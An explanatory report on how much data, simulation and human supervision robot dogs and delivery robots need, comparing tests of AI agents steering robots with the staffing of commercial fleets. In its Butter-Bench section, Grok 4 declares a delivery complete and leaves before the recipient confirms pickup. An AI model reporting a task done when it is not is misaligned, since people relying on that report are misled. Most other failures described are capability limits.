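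| FrodoBots-2K | About 2,000 | Steered sidewalk robots over the internet | About $40,000 |
| Suomela and colleagues, after cleaning | 4,565 | Steered sidewalk robots over the internet | $91,300 |

A company with more than 100 robot dogs could exceed any of the smaller datasets (SCAND, EgoWalk or the Coco recordings) in two days, with ten walkers on five-hour shifts. Public data is still useful, though. In October 2026, *Training Generalist Navigation Policies via Action Self-Distillation* (2026) relied on FrodoBots-2K for its main results. Its method gives a model the robot's last eight positions as text and asks it to predict the next 16, which cover 6.4 seconds. During training, a "teacher" version of the prompt also includes the path the robot actually took. Recorded walks can therefore train models that take written prompts, as well as conventional navigation programs.

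### More places or more hours

Suomela and colleagues tested whether a company should record more hours or visit more places. They trained 21 versions of one program, varying the number of locations and the hours recorded at each. The programs drove small wheeled robots on sidewalks in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana, attempting each route three times. Including the team's other tests, the robots covered 125 kilometers in 120 hours.

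Doubling the number of training locations reduced failures by about 15%. Adding hours from the same places made almost no difference, and the benefit seemed to stop at around two hours per location. *Teach and Grow* (2026), which reviews research on how robots improve with data, reports a similar pattern in other imitation-learning experiments, where variety is often more valuable than repeating the same condition.

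At a 15% reduction per doubling, a company would need about 21 times as many locations to cut its failures in half. Wages would be a small part of the bill. Two hours in each of the dataset's 161 locations would take 322 hours, or $6,440 at Dimensional's rate, but the locations are in 35 countries. FrodoBots could cover them because it already had robots there and its players steered from home.

Dimensional's walkers all started from one office in Dogpatch. Suomela and colleagues counted recordings as one location if they passed within 100 meters of each other, directly or through a chain of other recordings, so all of these walks would count as one. That count probably understates the variety of a long walk across San Francisco, which could include warehouses, steep hills and crowded shopping streets. But repeated laps of the blocks near the office would soon add little variety.

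The researchers also measured the value of local recordings. A program trained only on 25 hours from the test location needed 18.6 interventions per kilometer. One trained on 3,600 hours from elsewhere needed 8.6, and adding the 25 local hours reduced this to 6.7. The average distance to the first failure also rose from 64 meters to 123. Twenty-five hours would cost Dimensional $500 in wages, so adding a little local walking to a large, varied collection looks worthwhile.

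Programs trained only on the local recordings did poorly because they mostly memorized the route. In Wuhan, where the robot passed through the same central spot several times with different goals, the local program often took the wrong path. Dimensional could run into the same problem if it trained an agent on a few fixed routes and then tested it on them. The robot might appear able to walk around a city when it had only learned those routes.

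### Free video and clumsy steering

Paid walkers also compete with people who film their walks and put the videos online. Liu and colleagues collected more than 2,000 hours of these videos. Software estimated the camera's movement between frames, and the researchers used this movement as the action, so nobody had to steer a robot or label the videos by hand. They adjusted for differences in step length so that a robot dog could learn from a person's stride.

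Trained on more than 1,000 hours of video and no robot recordings, the program predicted the direction of travel better than ViNT, an earlier navigation program that had extra training on the New York walks. The team then added the six hours of robot-dog recordings to its program's training and tested it on a Go1, with targets 50 to 100 meters away. It succeeded in 77.3% of attempts, compared with 57.1% for ViNT. It always succeeded on straight routes but made only about two-thirds of the turns. Each type of route had only 8 to 14 attempts, so a single run could change its success rate by 7 to 13 percentage points.

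In a comparison using 1,000 hours of video, the six hours still reduced the program's largest direction errors from an average of 17.0 degrees to 15.2. In the Coco tests, which used another robot, Liu and colleagues' original program needed 19 interventions on the 400-meter route, and retraining it on the company's own recordings reduced this to 11. Free video can apparently replace most of the hours in a training set, but a company still benefits from some recordings made with its own robots.

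Low-cost steering data has a different problem. Players on the internet may react late, overcorrect or wander off. In *Learning to Drive Anywhere with Model-Based Reannotation*, Hirose, Ignatova and colleagues (2025) repaired such recordings before training on them. They first used small, accurate datasets and FrodoBots-2K to build a program that was good at short moves. Given where the robot was and where it went next, this program replaced the player's command with a better one. They then trained a second program on the corrected data to travel longer distances. The same method can also supply commands for online videos, which have none.

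The second program drove robots more than 300 meters through indoor and outdoor places that were new to it. Hirose and colleagues tested their programs in six cities on three continents, using several kinds of robots, including four-legged ones, on routes where pedestrians were among the obstacles. Their results suggest that Dimensional was right not to ask for experience. If software can correct an online player's steering, it can probably also correct the steering of a beginner who has the robot in plain view.

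Relabeling can improve a poor command, but it can't provide data from a street that nobody visited. Walkers are therefore most useful where few recordings exist, for example on a wet San Francisco hill seen from the height of a robot dog. Liu and colleagues found that their program did relatively poorly on detours, which they attributed to a shortage of detours in the videos. They also found that the robot recordings helped most with detours. A company could pay walkers to look for construction sites and blocked sidewalks rather than take ordinary walks.

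### Simulation

A simulated robot needs no walker and can fall off a curb repeatedly without damage. In an earlier experiment, *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025) trained the same program on simulated data and on real recordings, then ran each version on a small wheeled robot in apartments, offices and other indoor spaces. In the simulator, a script with full information about the building supplied the correct actions automatically.

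With 1.2 million samples each, the program trained on real recordings completed 44% of 63 runs, compared with 22% for the one trained on simulated data. Increasing the simulated data to 12 million samples raised that program's success rate to 75%. The researchers did not have 12 million real samples, so they couldn't tell whether the same increase would have helped the program trained on real recordings as much.

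They attribute much of the advantage to DAgger, which is easy to run when the expert is a script and collisions do no damage. A program trained on 12 million simulated samples without corrections completed 23% of 30 real runs, while one trained with DAgger's corrections completed 80%. In the simulator, the same two programs had scored 87% and 91%, so a simulated test would have missed nearly all of the difference. The program trained on real recordings, which also had no corrections, sometimes got stuck spinning in place.

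These were slow trips of 5 to 25 meters. The researchers stayed indoors to keep the real spaces similar to the simulated ones. Liu and colleagues argue that sidewalk behavior is hard to simulate because a robot has to obey traffic signals and leave people enough room as well as avoid walls. If a simulated crowd always stepped aside, a robot dog would learn to expect real people to do the same.

Recordings can also be used to build a simulator. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes how the developers of openpilot, a driver-assistance program, built two simulators from recordings of human driving. Both generate new camera images in response to a driving program's steering. One shifts the recorded scene to match the car's new position, and the other uses a world model, a program that predicts what the camera would see next. The driving program could make mistakes and practice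 recovering from them without endangering anyone, and the developers used the results in a product that assists drivers on real roads. The work covered steering but not speed, and a robot on a sidewalk also has to slow down and wait. A simulator for it would have to predict how pedestrians respond when the robot does so.

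## Controlled tests of AI agents steering robots

Pomichter based his verdict on Dimensional's comparison of people and AI agents controlling the same robot dogs. According to Maxwell, he also concluded that "humans are still needed in the loop", meaning a person still has to steer the robot, supervise it or approve its actions.

Dimensional does not appear to have published the routes, success rates or model names, so "very bad" could mean that an agent finished eight out of ten walks when people finished all of them, that it never got past the first corner, or that it always arrived but took an hour to go around the block.

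The most important missing detail is probably which model Dimensional used, because models changed a great deal that autumn. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. A Yale doctoral student told Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, that the model's control of robot arms "kind of shocked people" in the field. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, three weeks after the Times article, so Dimensional can't have used it. If Dimensional ran the comparison in the summer, it didn't use GPT-6 Astra either.

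"Controlling hardware" is also a broad phrase. An agent might write the code that connects to a robot and operates it. It might choose where the robot goes next and leave the movement to other software. Or it might steer as Dimensional's walkers do, watching the camera feed and correcting the robot's course as it walks. Agents are much better at some of these jobs than at others.

### Writing code for a robot dog

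In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked eight of its researchers and engineers to get a Unitree Go2 to fetch a beach ball. None of them had much experience with robots. Anthropic divided them at random into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude (*Project Fetch*, 2025).

The teams started by driving the robot with the manufacturer's remote control. Then they had to connect a computer to the robot's camera and lidar and write their own program for driving the robot. Finally, they had to write a program that would find the ball and bring it back without a human driver.

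The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. The biggest difference was in connecting to the robot. Incorrect information online led the team without Claude to give up on the easiest method, and it still had no connection at lunchtime. The organizers eventually gave that team a hint.

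The team without Claude was still faster at writing a driving program and plotting the robot's position, although its drivers had only occasional still images, while Claude's team had live video. Claude's team also wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, so it can't give a reliable estimate of how much Claude helps. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people.

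At the time of the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 and got a stronger result. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands, but didn't help with the programming.

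Four tasks that both human teams had finished took the team without Claude 361 minutes and the team with it 181 minutes. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials. Anthropic was testing its own product and ran only three trials, but the gap is too large for either limitation to change the conclusion. Pomichter's claim is too strong if it includes writing code to connect to a robot, read its sensors and drive it.

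Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball, but it knocked the ball around too clumsily to bring it back. People with a remote control had learned to do this with some practice, because they could see the ball drift and adjust the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of it.

Writing the program that keeps a robot upright is much harder than writing one that sends it driving commands. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) asked models to write balancing programs for simulated robots. Several models balanced a Go2 for almost two seconds, about as long as the test required, but none got a Unitree G1 humanoid up off the floor. This weakness matters little for walking a robot dog, since Unitree supplies the balancing program with the robot.

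### Choosing where to go next

Picking destinations ought to suit a language model better than steering, because it doesn't require quick reactions. Andon Labs, a company that has also put AI models in charge of vending machines, tested this with a small wheeled robot that could already make maps, plan paths and avoid obstacles. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) evaluated how well six models could use the robot to deliver butter to someone in the building. A model could send the robot to a point on the map, drive it a set distance, turn it, take photos and exchange messages with people.

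Three people then did the same tasks through a web page that gave them the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the building's layout in advance. This comparison was fairer in one respect than a walk in Dogpatch, where the person with the remote can see the whole street and an agent has only the robot's sensor data.

The table gives the success rate for people on each task and the highest rate that any of the six models reached.

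| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drive to the exit and find the packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 100% | 80% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 100% | 0% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms the pickup | 67% | 20% |
| Plan a long route in stages of up to 4 meters | 100% | 60% |
| Complete the whole errand within 15 minutes | 100% | 40% |

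People averaged 95% across the tasks. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, which was 12 successes in 30 runs. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 37% and GPT-5 scored 30%. Each model tried each task only five times, so one lucky run could add 20 percentage points to a model's score on that task.

Opus 4.1 scored 60% for route planning, but luck played a part, and Sharrock and colleagues don't credit the result to skill. The models kept choosing points in a straight line toward the goal, even when a wall was in the way, and after several failed attempts the robot sometimes drifted around the corner by accident.

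Other failures had more to do with responding to people than with navigation. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. A robot dog that gave a hesitating pedestrian as little time at a corner would set off too soon.

The models also had trouble with stairs, which they often could not tell from ramps. One model drove the robot over the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them as a warning. A sidewalk curb could cause the same accident.

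These results support Pomichter, but they date from October 2025, and no Butter-Bench scores for newer models were found. Later tests with other robots are more favorable. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on a simulated competition among four general-purpose models. They did better than systems built specifically for robots at following instructions and understanding where things were, but worse at complicated movements such as opening doors and pouring. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the four at 76.28%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

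Memory clearly helped in that competition. With a record of its earlier actions, a model put a block into a box in all four layouts of one task. Without the record, it succeeded in only two, and in the others it picked up the block, then repeated the same failed movement. Such results make it hard to attribute an agent's poor performance to the model alone, because the developer decides how much of the past the agent can see.

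A test called HumanCLAW was much harder for the models. According to topicqueue's *Gemini Robotics Released One Policy From Feet to Fingertips*, the test put nine models in charge of a simulated body for 1,218 episodes, while other software executed each movement. The best model succeeded 16.8% of the time. The models tended to lose track of the body they controlled, and choosing good destinations isn't enough to solve that problem.

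The choices the software offers also matter. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 25% of attempts at a fairly simple task when it had to choose among ready-made movements from written descriptions, but in 90% of attempts at a harder task when it steered the arms itself using camera images.

A poor set of skills in dimOS could likewise make a capable model look bad. Toropov's result may not apply to walking, though, because a two-centimeter error that makes a gripper miss a cup wouldn't matter for a robot dog walking to a destination.

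It was fair in 2025 to call AI agents "very bad" at choosing goals, but that is probably too strong for the best models now, at least indoors with a good map. None of these tests took place on a street, where an agent would also have to decide when it was safe to cross.

### Steering from moment to moment

The closest published match to the walker's job is a set of eleven simulated tasks that Berman and colleagues gave to models controlling a Go2. The models set the robot's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn, and a ready-made program moved the legs. The models occasionally received an image from the robot's front camera.

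One task was to walk to a table marked with a large blue X, about 25 feet away. In others, the model had to get through a maze, find its way back after the markers along the route had disappeared, or notice that the robot was drifting off course because something was altering its commands. Claude Mythos Preview did best, with a combined score of 54 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 40. The score includes partial credit on some tasks, so it isn't a success rate.

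The researchers tried several aids to find out what limited the models' performance. Coloring the image to show distance made little difference, but giving the model the robot's heading in degrees helped every version they tested. The models could often interpret the images well enough but failed to track the robot's direction and position. A robot dog could supply a compass reading, so part of this problem is easy to fix.

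Poor planning was harder to fix. In one task, the models saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write all their commands before the robot moved. Most improved after a few practice runs. But on a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, despite 20 practice runs.

Berman and colleagues then used a real Go2 in an office. Models could usually find the table with the blue X by turning the robot until the table came into view, but they often stopped more than a meter short. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot toward the table's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it. Opus 4.6 identified a small trash can and classified it as out of the way, then walked the robot straight into it. One of the robot's legs caught on the can, and the robot dragged the can for a couple of meters.

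The researchers also tested whether models could take the robot once around the office hallways using only the camera. Every model failed, whatever software or extra help it had. Some missed the opening to the next corridor. Others wrongly inferred that the robot had already turned, or turned it so far that it went back the way it had come.

This trial is the best independent support for Pomichter's conclusion. It used the same model of robot that his company probably used, and a lap of the hallways is easier than a lap of the block because the floor is flat and there are no cars. But the trial was informal, had few runs, and was over by July, before OpenAI released any version of GPT-6.

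Slow replies also made steering harder. The models usually took 5 to 15 seconds to respond when given one or two images, and typically 15 to 60 seconds at a high reasoning setting. A robot walking at half a meter a second would travel 2.5 to 7.5 meters during one of the faster replies and up to 30 meters during a slower one, whereas a person with a remote can stop it as soon as a cyclist appears.

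GPT-6 Astra was also slow. Williams found that it had to pause for seconds before each movement of a robot arm. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told him that Astra doesn't react well to sudden changes and is far too large to run on the robot, so a robot would still need a small model on board in case the internet connection failed. The MIT researcher Phillip Isola also lists delay and reliability as limitations, but in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) he suspects that engineers can overcome both.

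An agent can get around the delay by writing a program that does the fast steering, then watching the result and changing the program when something goes wrong. Coding ability therefore matters much more for controlling a moving robot than it might seem.

The most recent test in this group, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), gave models that option. It used ten household and industrial tasks for a simulated Unitree G1. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

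GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, in 41. With partial credit, they scored 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7, respectively. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor.

Every model also completed every navigation episode, walking the robot to its goal without moving a package. The models failed mostly at handling objects. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. "Very bad at controlling hardware" fairly describes the laundry results but not the walking.

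It is unclear why navigation went so well in November when every model had failed in a real hallway by July. The newer models may be better, but they also had practice, and a simulator has no glare, slipping feet or slow wireless connection. The packages also stayed in place, unlike pedestrians.

Pomichter was probably right in October about steering on a sidewalk. No published test shows a general-purpose model guiding a robot dog along a busy street as well as a beginner with a remote control.

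### A factory task and an open sidewalk

Robots do much better when engineers train them for a particular job. On November 10, Google DeepMind announced a model for robots in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). In a proof of concept, a humanoid using the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

Many of these systems are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Williams traces them to RT-2, a system Google made by training an existing language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations.

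The method has worked better than some specialists expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist says he had assumed a robot would need to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone. He explains that its models learn each task from hundreds of demonstrations.

Hundreds of repetitions can cover most of what happens at a workstation, because the parts are known, the lighting is steady, and the company controls who goes near the robot. None of this is true of a sidewalk, where the robot may meet a skateboarder, a sprinkler and a loose dog on the same block, and its training data may not include any of them.

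Mistakes on the street can also be harder to recover from. If a robot drops a car part, it can often try again, or a worker can pick the part up, but a robot may not be able to try again after stepping off a curb at the wrong moment.

On a long walk, a robot might also face 50 situations it could get wrong, such as driveways, crossings and people coming the other way. If the 96% success rate applied to each one, and one mistake didn't make another more likely, the robot would complete only about 13% of these walks without an error.

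The factory result is still impressive. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in 100 attempts, and a reported success rate is much better evidence. But he also notes that a general-purpose robot has to change its plan when something unexpected happens, such as a child running into the kitchen. Production lines are designed largely to prevent surprises.

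A better comparison for Dimensional is a system trained to navigate, such as Robostral Navigate from the French AI company Mistral. According to topicqueue's *LeRobot v0.6.0 Adds World Models, Reward Models, and an Open GR00T*, the model receives a camera image and a plain-language instruction, then marks the point in the image that the robot should move toward, without having to estimate the distance in meters.

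Training on sidewalk recordings hasn't solved the problem either. The program that He and colleagues trained this way still failed to avoid some pedestrians who crossed its path. Pomichter's remark about people staying in the loop could therefore apply to specialized software as well as to agents.

Combining a general-purpose model with a specialized one can make performance worse. When Berman and colleagues let language models supervise a trained program for a robot arm, every model did worse on familiar tasks than the program did alone. Mythos Preview, otherwise the strongest model, overruled the program too often. The best models did have some successes on three new tasks that the program could not do at all.

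The same thing could happen with a robot dog. An agent that kept interrupting a good route planner would make an ordinary walk worse, even if it helped when the robot met a closed sidewalk. Dimensional would need to run its navigation software without an agent as well to tell how much of a poor result came from the agent's interference.

### How fast the scores are changing

The best scores on robot tests rose faster in the autumn of 2026 than in the year before. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot and repeats each task 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. The newer model was the first in this test to tie a knot and the first to spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

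Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found a similar jump across many tests. Playground, which evaluates robot software, rates each system by its odds of outscoring a rival. The best system's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. These odds don't measure how many more tasks robots can do. On five tests that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%.

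General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed only for robots. In early September, Isola wrote that robots controlled by language models were "still far less performant than dedicated solutions". The ranking measures how well a system does a task more than how quickly, so Isola could still be right about robots that have to work at a useful speed.

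The same models remain slow and expensive. In one test with real robots, the best language model finished about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task took around 30 minutes and cost $115 in model fees, enough to pay one of Dimensional's walkers for almost six hours.

Playground calculates that if the pace since September lasts another year, the best model will finish nine in ten of those tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would finish about a quarter of them. Three months is a short time to base a forecast on, and most of the recent jump came from two models that came out within eight days of each other.

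Most of these gains were also in moving objects with robot arms, which is a different skill from keeping track of a position along a street. Repeating the office loop with GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would help show whether the gains carry over, and would need only a Go2, a hallway and someone to catch the robot before it reached the glass door.

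## How much human help robots in service need

In several of the tests with real robots, a researcher stood nearby to stop the machine if something went wrong. A company that uses robots has to pay for such a supervisor, so it has good reason to find out how few people it needs. Its staffing is therefore evidence of how much robots can do alone, at least on the jobs it chooses for them.

Some robots already need far less than one person each to help them. But the patrol dog in Atlanta that the Times mentioned alongside Dimensional's plans relies on people for most of the important decisions. The delivery company Serve Robotics publishes how many robots it runs but not how often someone has to help them.

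### Walkers, operators, supervisors and reviewers

Dimensional's walker steers one robot the whole time and can see the street directly. A remote operator may also steer the whole time but sees only what the robot's cameras show. *You can hire these humanoid robots to clean your home* (ABC7 News, 2026) describes a San Francisco startup that offers humanoid house cleaners for $30 an hour. A person operates the robot remotely from a central location with some help from AI.

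Other remote operators take over only when a robot gets stuck. In Tokyo convenience stores, robots from the company Telexistence restock shelves, and pilots in the Philippines take control about 4% of the time, using virtual reality headsets and joysticks. The figure, which could mean 4% of working time or 4% of attempts, comes from Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*, a summary of reporting by the news site Rest of World.

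A supervisor looks after several robots at once and helps whichever one needs it. An alert reviewer decides whether something a robot has detected calls for action, without following the robot's movements. Daxbot, which supplies patrol robots, says trained operators review every alert before passing it on. Angelo (2026) reports that robot dogs at data centers also find their own way around and alert people to security problems. Pomichter reviews alerts himself when the office patrol texts him.

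The times and ratios in this table are rough estimates, since companies seldom publish them.

| Arrangement | Who or what notices a failure | Time before the person can act | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Walker beside the robot | The walker | Under a second | 1 |
| Remote operator | The operator, if the camera shows it | About a second while steering, longer when taking over | 1 while steering |
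| Supervisor of several robots | Usually the robot's software, which requests help | Several seconds to a few minutes | 5 to 30 |
| Alert reviewer | Detection software, for the events it looks for | A minute or more | Dozens |

A walker can see that a robot is heading for the curb even when its software rates the path as safe. A supervisor watching ten screens may miss it, and a robot that hasn't detected a problem won't request help. When Claude Opus 4.6 walked a Go2 into a trash can, for example, a remote supervisor would have received no warning. Few interventions can therefore mean either that the software is good or that nobody saw it fail.

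A company can start with a walker and later do without one. The security firm Asylon tested DroneDog, a patrol robot based on Boston Dynamics' Spot, at a site belonging to the logistics company GXO. According to ASIS International, an association for security professionals, an operator first walked behind the robot and controlled it with a tablet. Electrek's *THEY TOOK R JOBS* (2026) reports that DroneDog now patrols with human monitors and returns to its charger by itself. Dimensional may also need its walkers only temporarily, although a city sidewalk is much less predictable than a company's grounds.

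### The patrol dog in Atlanta

The Times described a robot dog that already does the kind of security work Pomichter has in mind. It patrols an Atlanta apartment complex with help from an operator in the Philippines. In 凤凰网's retelling, the robot is essentially a moving security camera for someone far away.

The retellings don't name the company, but it is probably Undaunted, an Atlanta startup that launched in January 2025. Its founder, Bryan Dinner, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it has operators in the United States and the Philippines, and that most properties choose the Filipino operators because of the price. Hunyar quotes that interview in *Flock-Connected RoboDogs*, a highly critical blog post. Dinner also appears in the newspaper's video *A robot dog patrols an Atlanta apartment* (2026). Another Atlanta patrol dog, Beth, had an operator in Bogotá, Colombia, according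 to Black Enterprise, so it doesn't fit the Times' description.

Hunyar writes that Undaunted uses Unitree Go2s, probably the same model that Dimensional's walkers took out. If so, a company already sells a service using this robot, and the question is how much of the work the robot does.

The GE Lofts complex has two of the robots. At night, people check alerts from the property's cameras and send a robot if they see something suspicious, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *'It was pretty cool'*. Someone can then speak through the robot and contact the authorities. Hoodline's *Atlanta Robo-Dog Stalks Castleberry Hill, Sends Trespassers Running* (2026), an AI-assisted article that draws on the company's account, adds that the robots have automated navigation and return to their chargers. The robot therefore probably does much of the routine walking itself, while people decide what is suspicious,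 when to send it and what to say.

Reports of a break-in at another complex in May differ on the robots' role. Robotics and Automation News (2026) wrote that the patrol systems "responded automatically" after cameras recorded suspects entering a garage. Dinner told WSB-TV that humans control the robots. He said his staff saw someone trying to break into cars, called the police and sent the robots. The police said officers at the scene spoke with the operator of a robotic dog and confirmed the suspect's identity.

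The police statement supports Dinner's claim that there was an operator, but it leaves unclear who or what was steering. Dinner also has a commercial reason to emphasize the human role, since he says residents like the service because people control it. His account of the result is harder to confirm. He told Urbanize Atlanta that a robot led officers to two hiding suspects, while WSB-TV's report of the arrest mentions only one, a 15-year-old.

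Undaunted's price limits how many people it can employ. Urbanize Atlanta reports that two robots with round-the-clock access to a monitoring center cost $3,000 a month. That is $4.11 an hour for both robots over a month of roughly 730 hours, and the fee also has to cover equipment and repairs. If the robots worked only eight hours a night, the fee would be about $12 an hour. An operator probably looks after several properties and gives one robot full attention only during an incident.

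According to Hunyar, one of Undaunted's operators is in the Philippines, 8,700 miles from the robot. A signal in optical fiber would need at least 0.14 seconds for the round trip, and a robot walking at half a meter a second would move 7 centimeters in that time. Video processing and indirect routes add to the delay, but a slow patrol robot can usually tolerate it. A lost connection is more serious, and Undaunted listed its networking among its "most immediate needs" when it advertised for an engineer.

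An operator that far away also can't physically help. Hunyar describes a video in which a woman had some sort of medical emergency, and the operator could only talk to her through the robot while she waited for aid.

By Dinner's count, the fleet grew from 60 robots to nearly 90 within a few months, but security robots have a poor record overall. For 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, Proof News reporters found at least 21 deployments since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. The company Knightscope had the most contracts and most of the cancellations. During a one-month test at San Antonio's airport, one of its robots struggled to navigate and respond to door alarms.

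We can learn less about the robots from why other programs ended. Salem, Oregon, for example, said it had run out of funding for its Daxbot patrol. Still, Knightscope has since bought a company that supplies human guards, so it no longer relies on robots alone to win security contracts.

### Delivery robots on public sidewalks

Delivery robots are a closer match for Dimensional's walks because they share the sidewalk with the public. Serve Robotics (2026), a publicly traded company, reported that an average of 792 of its robots made deliveries each day in the second quarter of 2026. Its robots were available for a combined 9,809 hours a day, or about 12 hours per active robot. A year earlier, it had 160 active robots and 1,723 available hours a day. Part of the growth came from an acquisition that added indoor robots to the 2026 figures.

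Serve Robotics says it has deployed more than 2,000 robots since 2021, up from just over 1,000 when it reported its results for the third quarter of 2025. Fewer than half are active on an average day. The others had not necessarily broken down, since Serve also had fewer Uber Eats orders than it expected.

These results don't include the number of interventions, incidents or robots per supervisor. Serve's annual report for 2024, available through CapEdge, lists errors by "human supervisors" among the company's risks, along with network and automation errors. Serve evidently uses supervisors, but it is unclear how many robots each one watches.

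Judging by its accounts, Serve probably had far fewer than one supervisor per available robot in the second quarter. Its robots were available for about 893,000 hours, and a supervisor for each of them at $20 an hour would have cost $17.9 million. Serve's cost of revenue and operations expenses came to $19.9 million, which presumably also had to cover repairs, equipment and field staff. A precise ratio is impossible to calculate because robots waiting for orders need little attention and Serve may pay supervisors less than $20 an hour.

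DoorDash has made a different choice with Dot, a 350-pound delivery robot that can travel at 20 miles an hour. When Dot launched in the Phoenix area, it could not be operated remotely, so field staff had to go out if it ran into trouble, according to *Meet Dot* (Klebanov, 2025). This saves the cost of remote drivers, but the robot might block a sidewalk until someone arrives to fix a problem that a remote operator could fix in seconds.

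Starship and Coco, two other delivery companies, are private and don't publish quarterly accounts like Serve's. Even less information is available about robot dogs that make deliveries. Robot.com's R-Dog was still a concept in August, with commercial service planned for 2027, according to *Meet R-Dog, the Robot Dog That Climbs Stairs With Packages* (Ticong, 2026). The company plans to connect the robot to fleet software that includes teleoperation.

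The available figures vary in how easily an outsider can check them.

| Figure | Where it comes from | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Serve: 792 active robots and 9,809 available hours a day | Company's own unaudited count | Only roughly, against its accounts |
| Serve: $12.0 million cost of revenue in the quarter | Company's unaudited accounts | Against its audited annual accounts |
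| Undaunted: nearly 90 robots | Founder's statement | By asking its customers |
| Telexistence: human help about 4% of the time | News summary | Not without the company's records |
| Security robots: at least 13 of 21 programs ended | Proof News, using contract holders and news articles | By contacting the same customers |

Serve's figures are good evidence that a large fleet can run every day without a person beside each robot, but not that the arrangement pays for itself. In the second quarter, Serve took in about $3.63 per available robot-hour, while its cost of revenue was about $13.46.

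The figures can also make the robots look more independent than they are. A company can choose wide sidewalks with good wireless coverage and turn down orders that require a difficult crossing. If a passer-by lifts a stuck robot over a curb, the company may record a normal delivery. Dimensional can't choose only easy streets if it wants software that works across a city.

### The labor in an hour of robot work

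When one person walks one robot, each hour of robot work takes an hour of human work. If one supervisor looks after ten robots instead, each robot-hour takes six minutes. At $20 an hour, the labor cost falls from $20 per robot-hour to $2.

Suppose each of those ten robots needs two minutes of help an hour. The supervisor is then busy for 20 minutes and free for 40, but needs some of that free time. If the robots run into trouble independently, more than a quarter of their requests will arrive while the supervisor is helping another robot. A robot can wait next to a wall but not halfway across a street. Heavy rain or a network failure could also stop all ten at once.

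The time spent helping a robot depends on the number of interventions and their average length. In practice, halving the number saves more time than halving the length, because the supervisor has to work out what has happened each time before doing anything about it.

For example, the two minutes might consist of four interventions of 30 seconds each, with 10 seconds to understand the scene and 20 to fix the problem. Halving the number of interventions reduces the total to 60 seconds, while halving the time to fix each problem reduces it only to 80. The company saves wages only if it then gives the supervisor more robots, so the table's figures are for a supervisor who still spends 20 minutes an hour helping.

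| Arrangement | Help per robot-hour | Robots per person | Paid labor per robot-hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One walker with one robot | Continuous | 1 | 60 minutes |
| One supervisor with ten robots | 120 seconds | 10 | 6 minutes |
| Half as many interventions | 60 seconds | 20 | 3 minutes |
| Same number, each fixed in half the time | 80 seconds | 15 | 4 minutes |

Two minutes of help an hour may be too low an estimate for a robot on a sidewalk. If Telexistence's 4% refers to working time, its robots need about 2.4 minutes an hour, but they work at shelves inside stores. When He and colleagues tested their program on a 400-meter sidewalk route, people had to intervene four times. At one meter a second, that would be 36 interventions an hour. If each took 30 seconds, a robot would need 18 minutes of help for every hour of walking, and a supervisor with the same workload could look after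 only one robot.

A commercial fleet may have easier routes, use better software or spend much of its time waiting for orders. Even so, a robot can complete most of a route by itself and still need too much help for one person to supervise ten robots.

With remote supervision, there is also nobody nearby to carry a broken robot home. If each robot needed a rescue once every 15 hours and each trip took 30 minutes, rescues would add two minutes of labor per robot-hour, as much as all the remote help in the ten-robot example.

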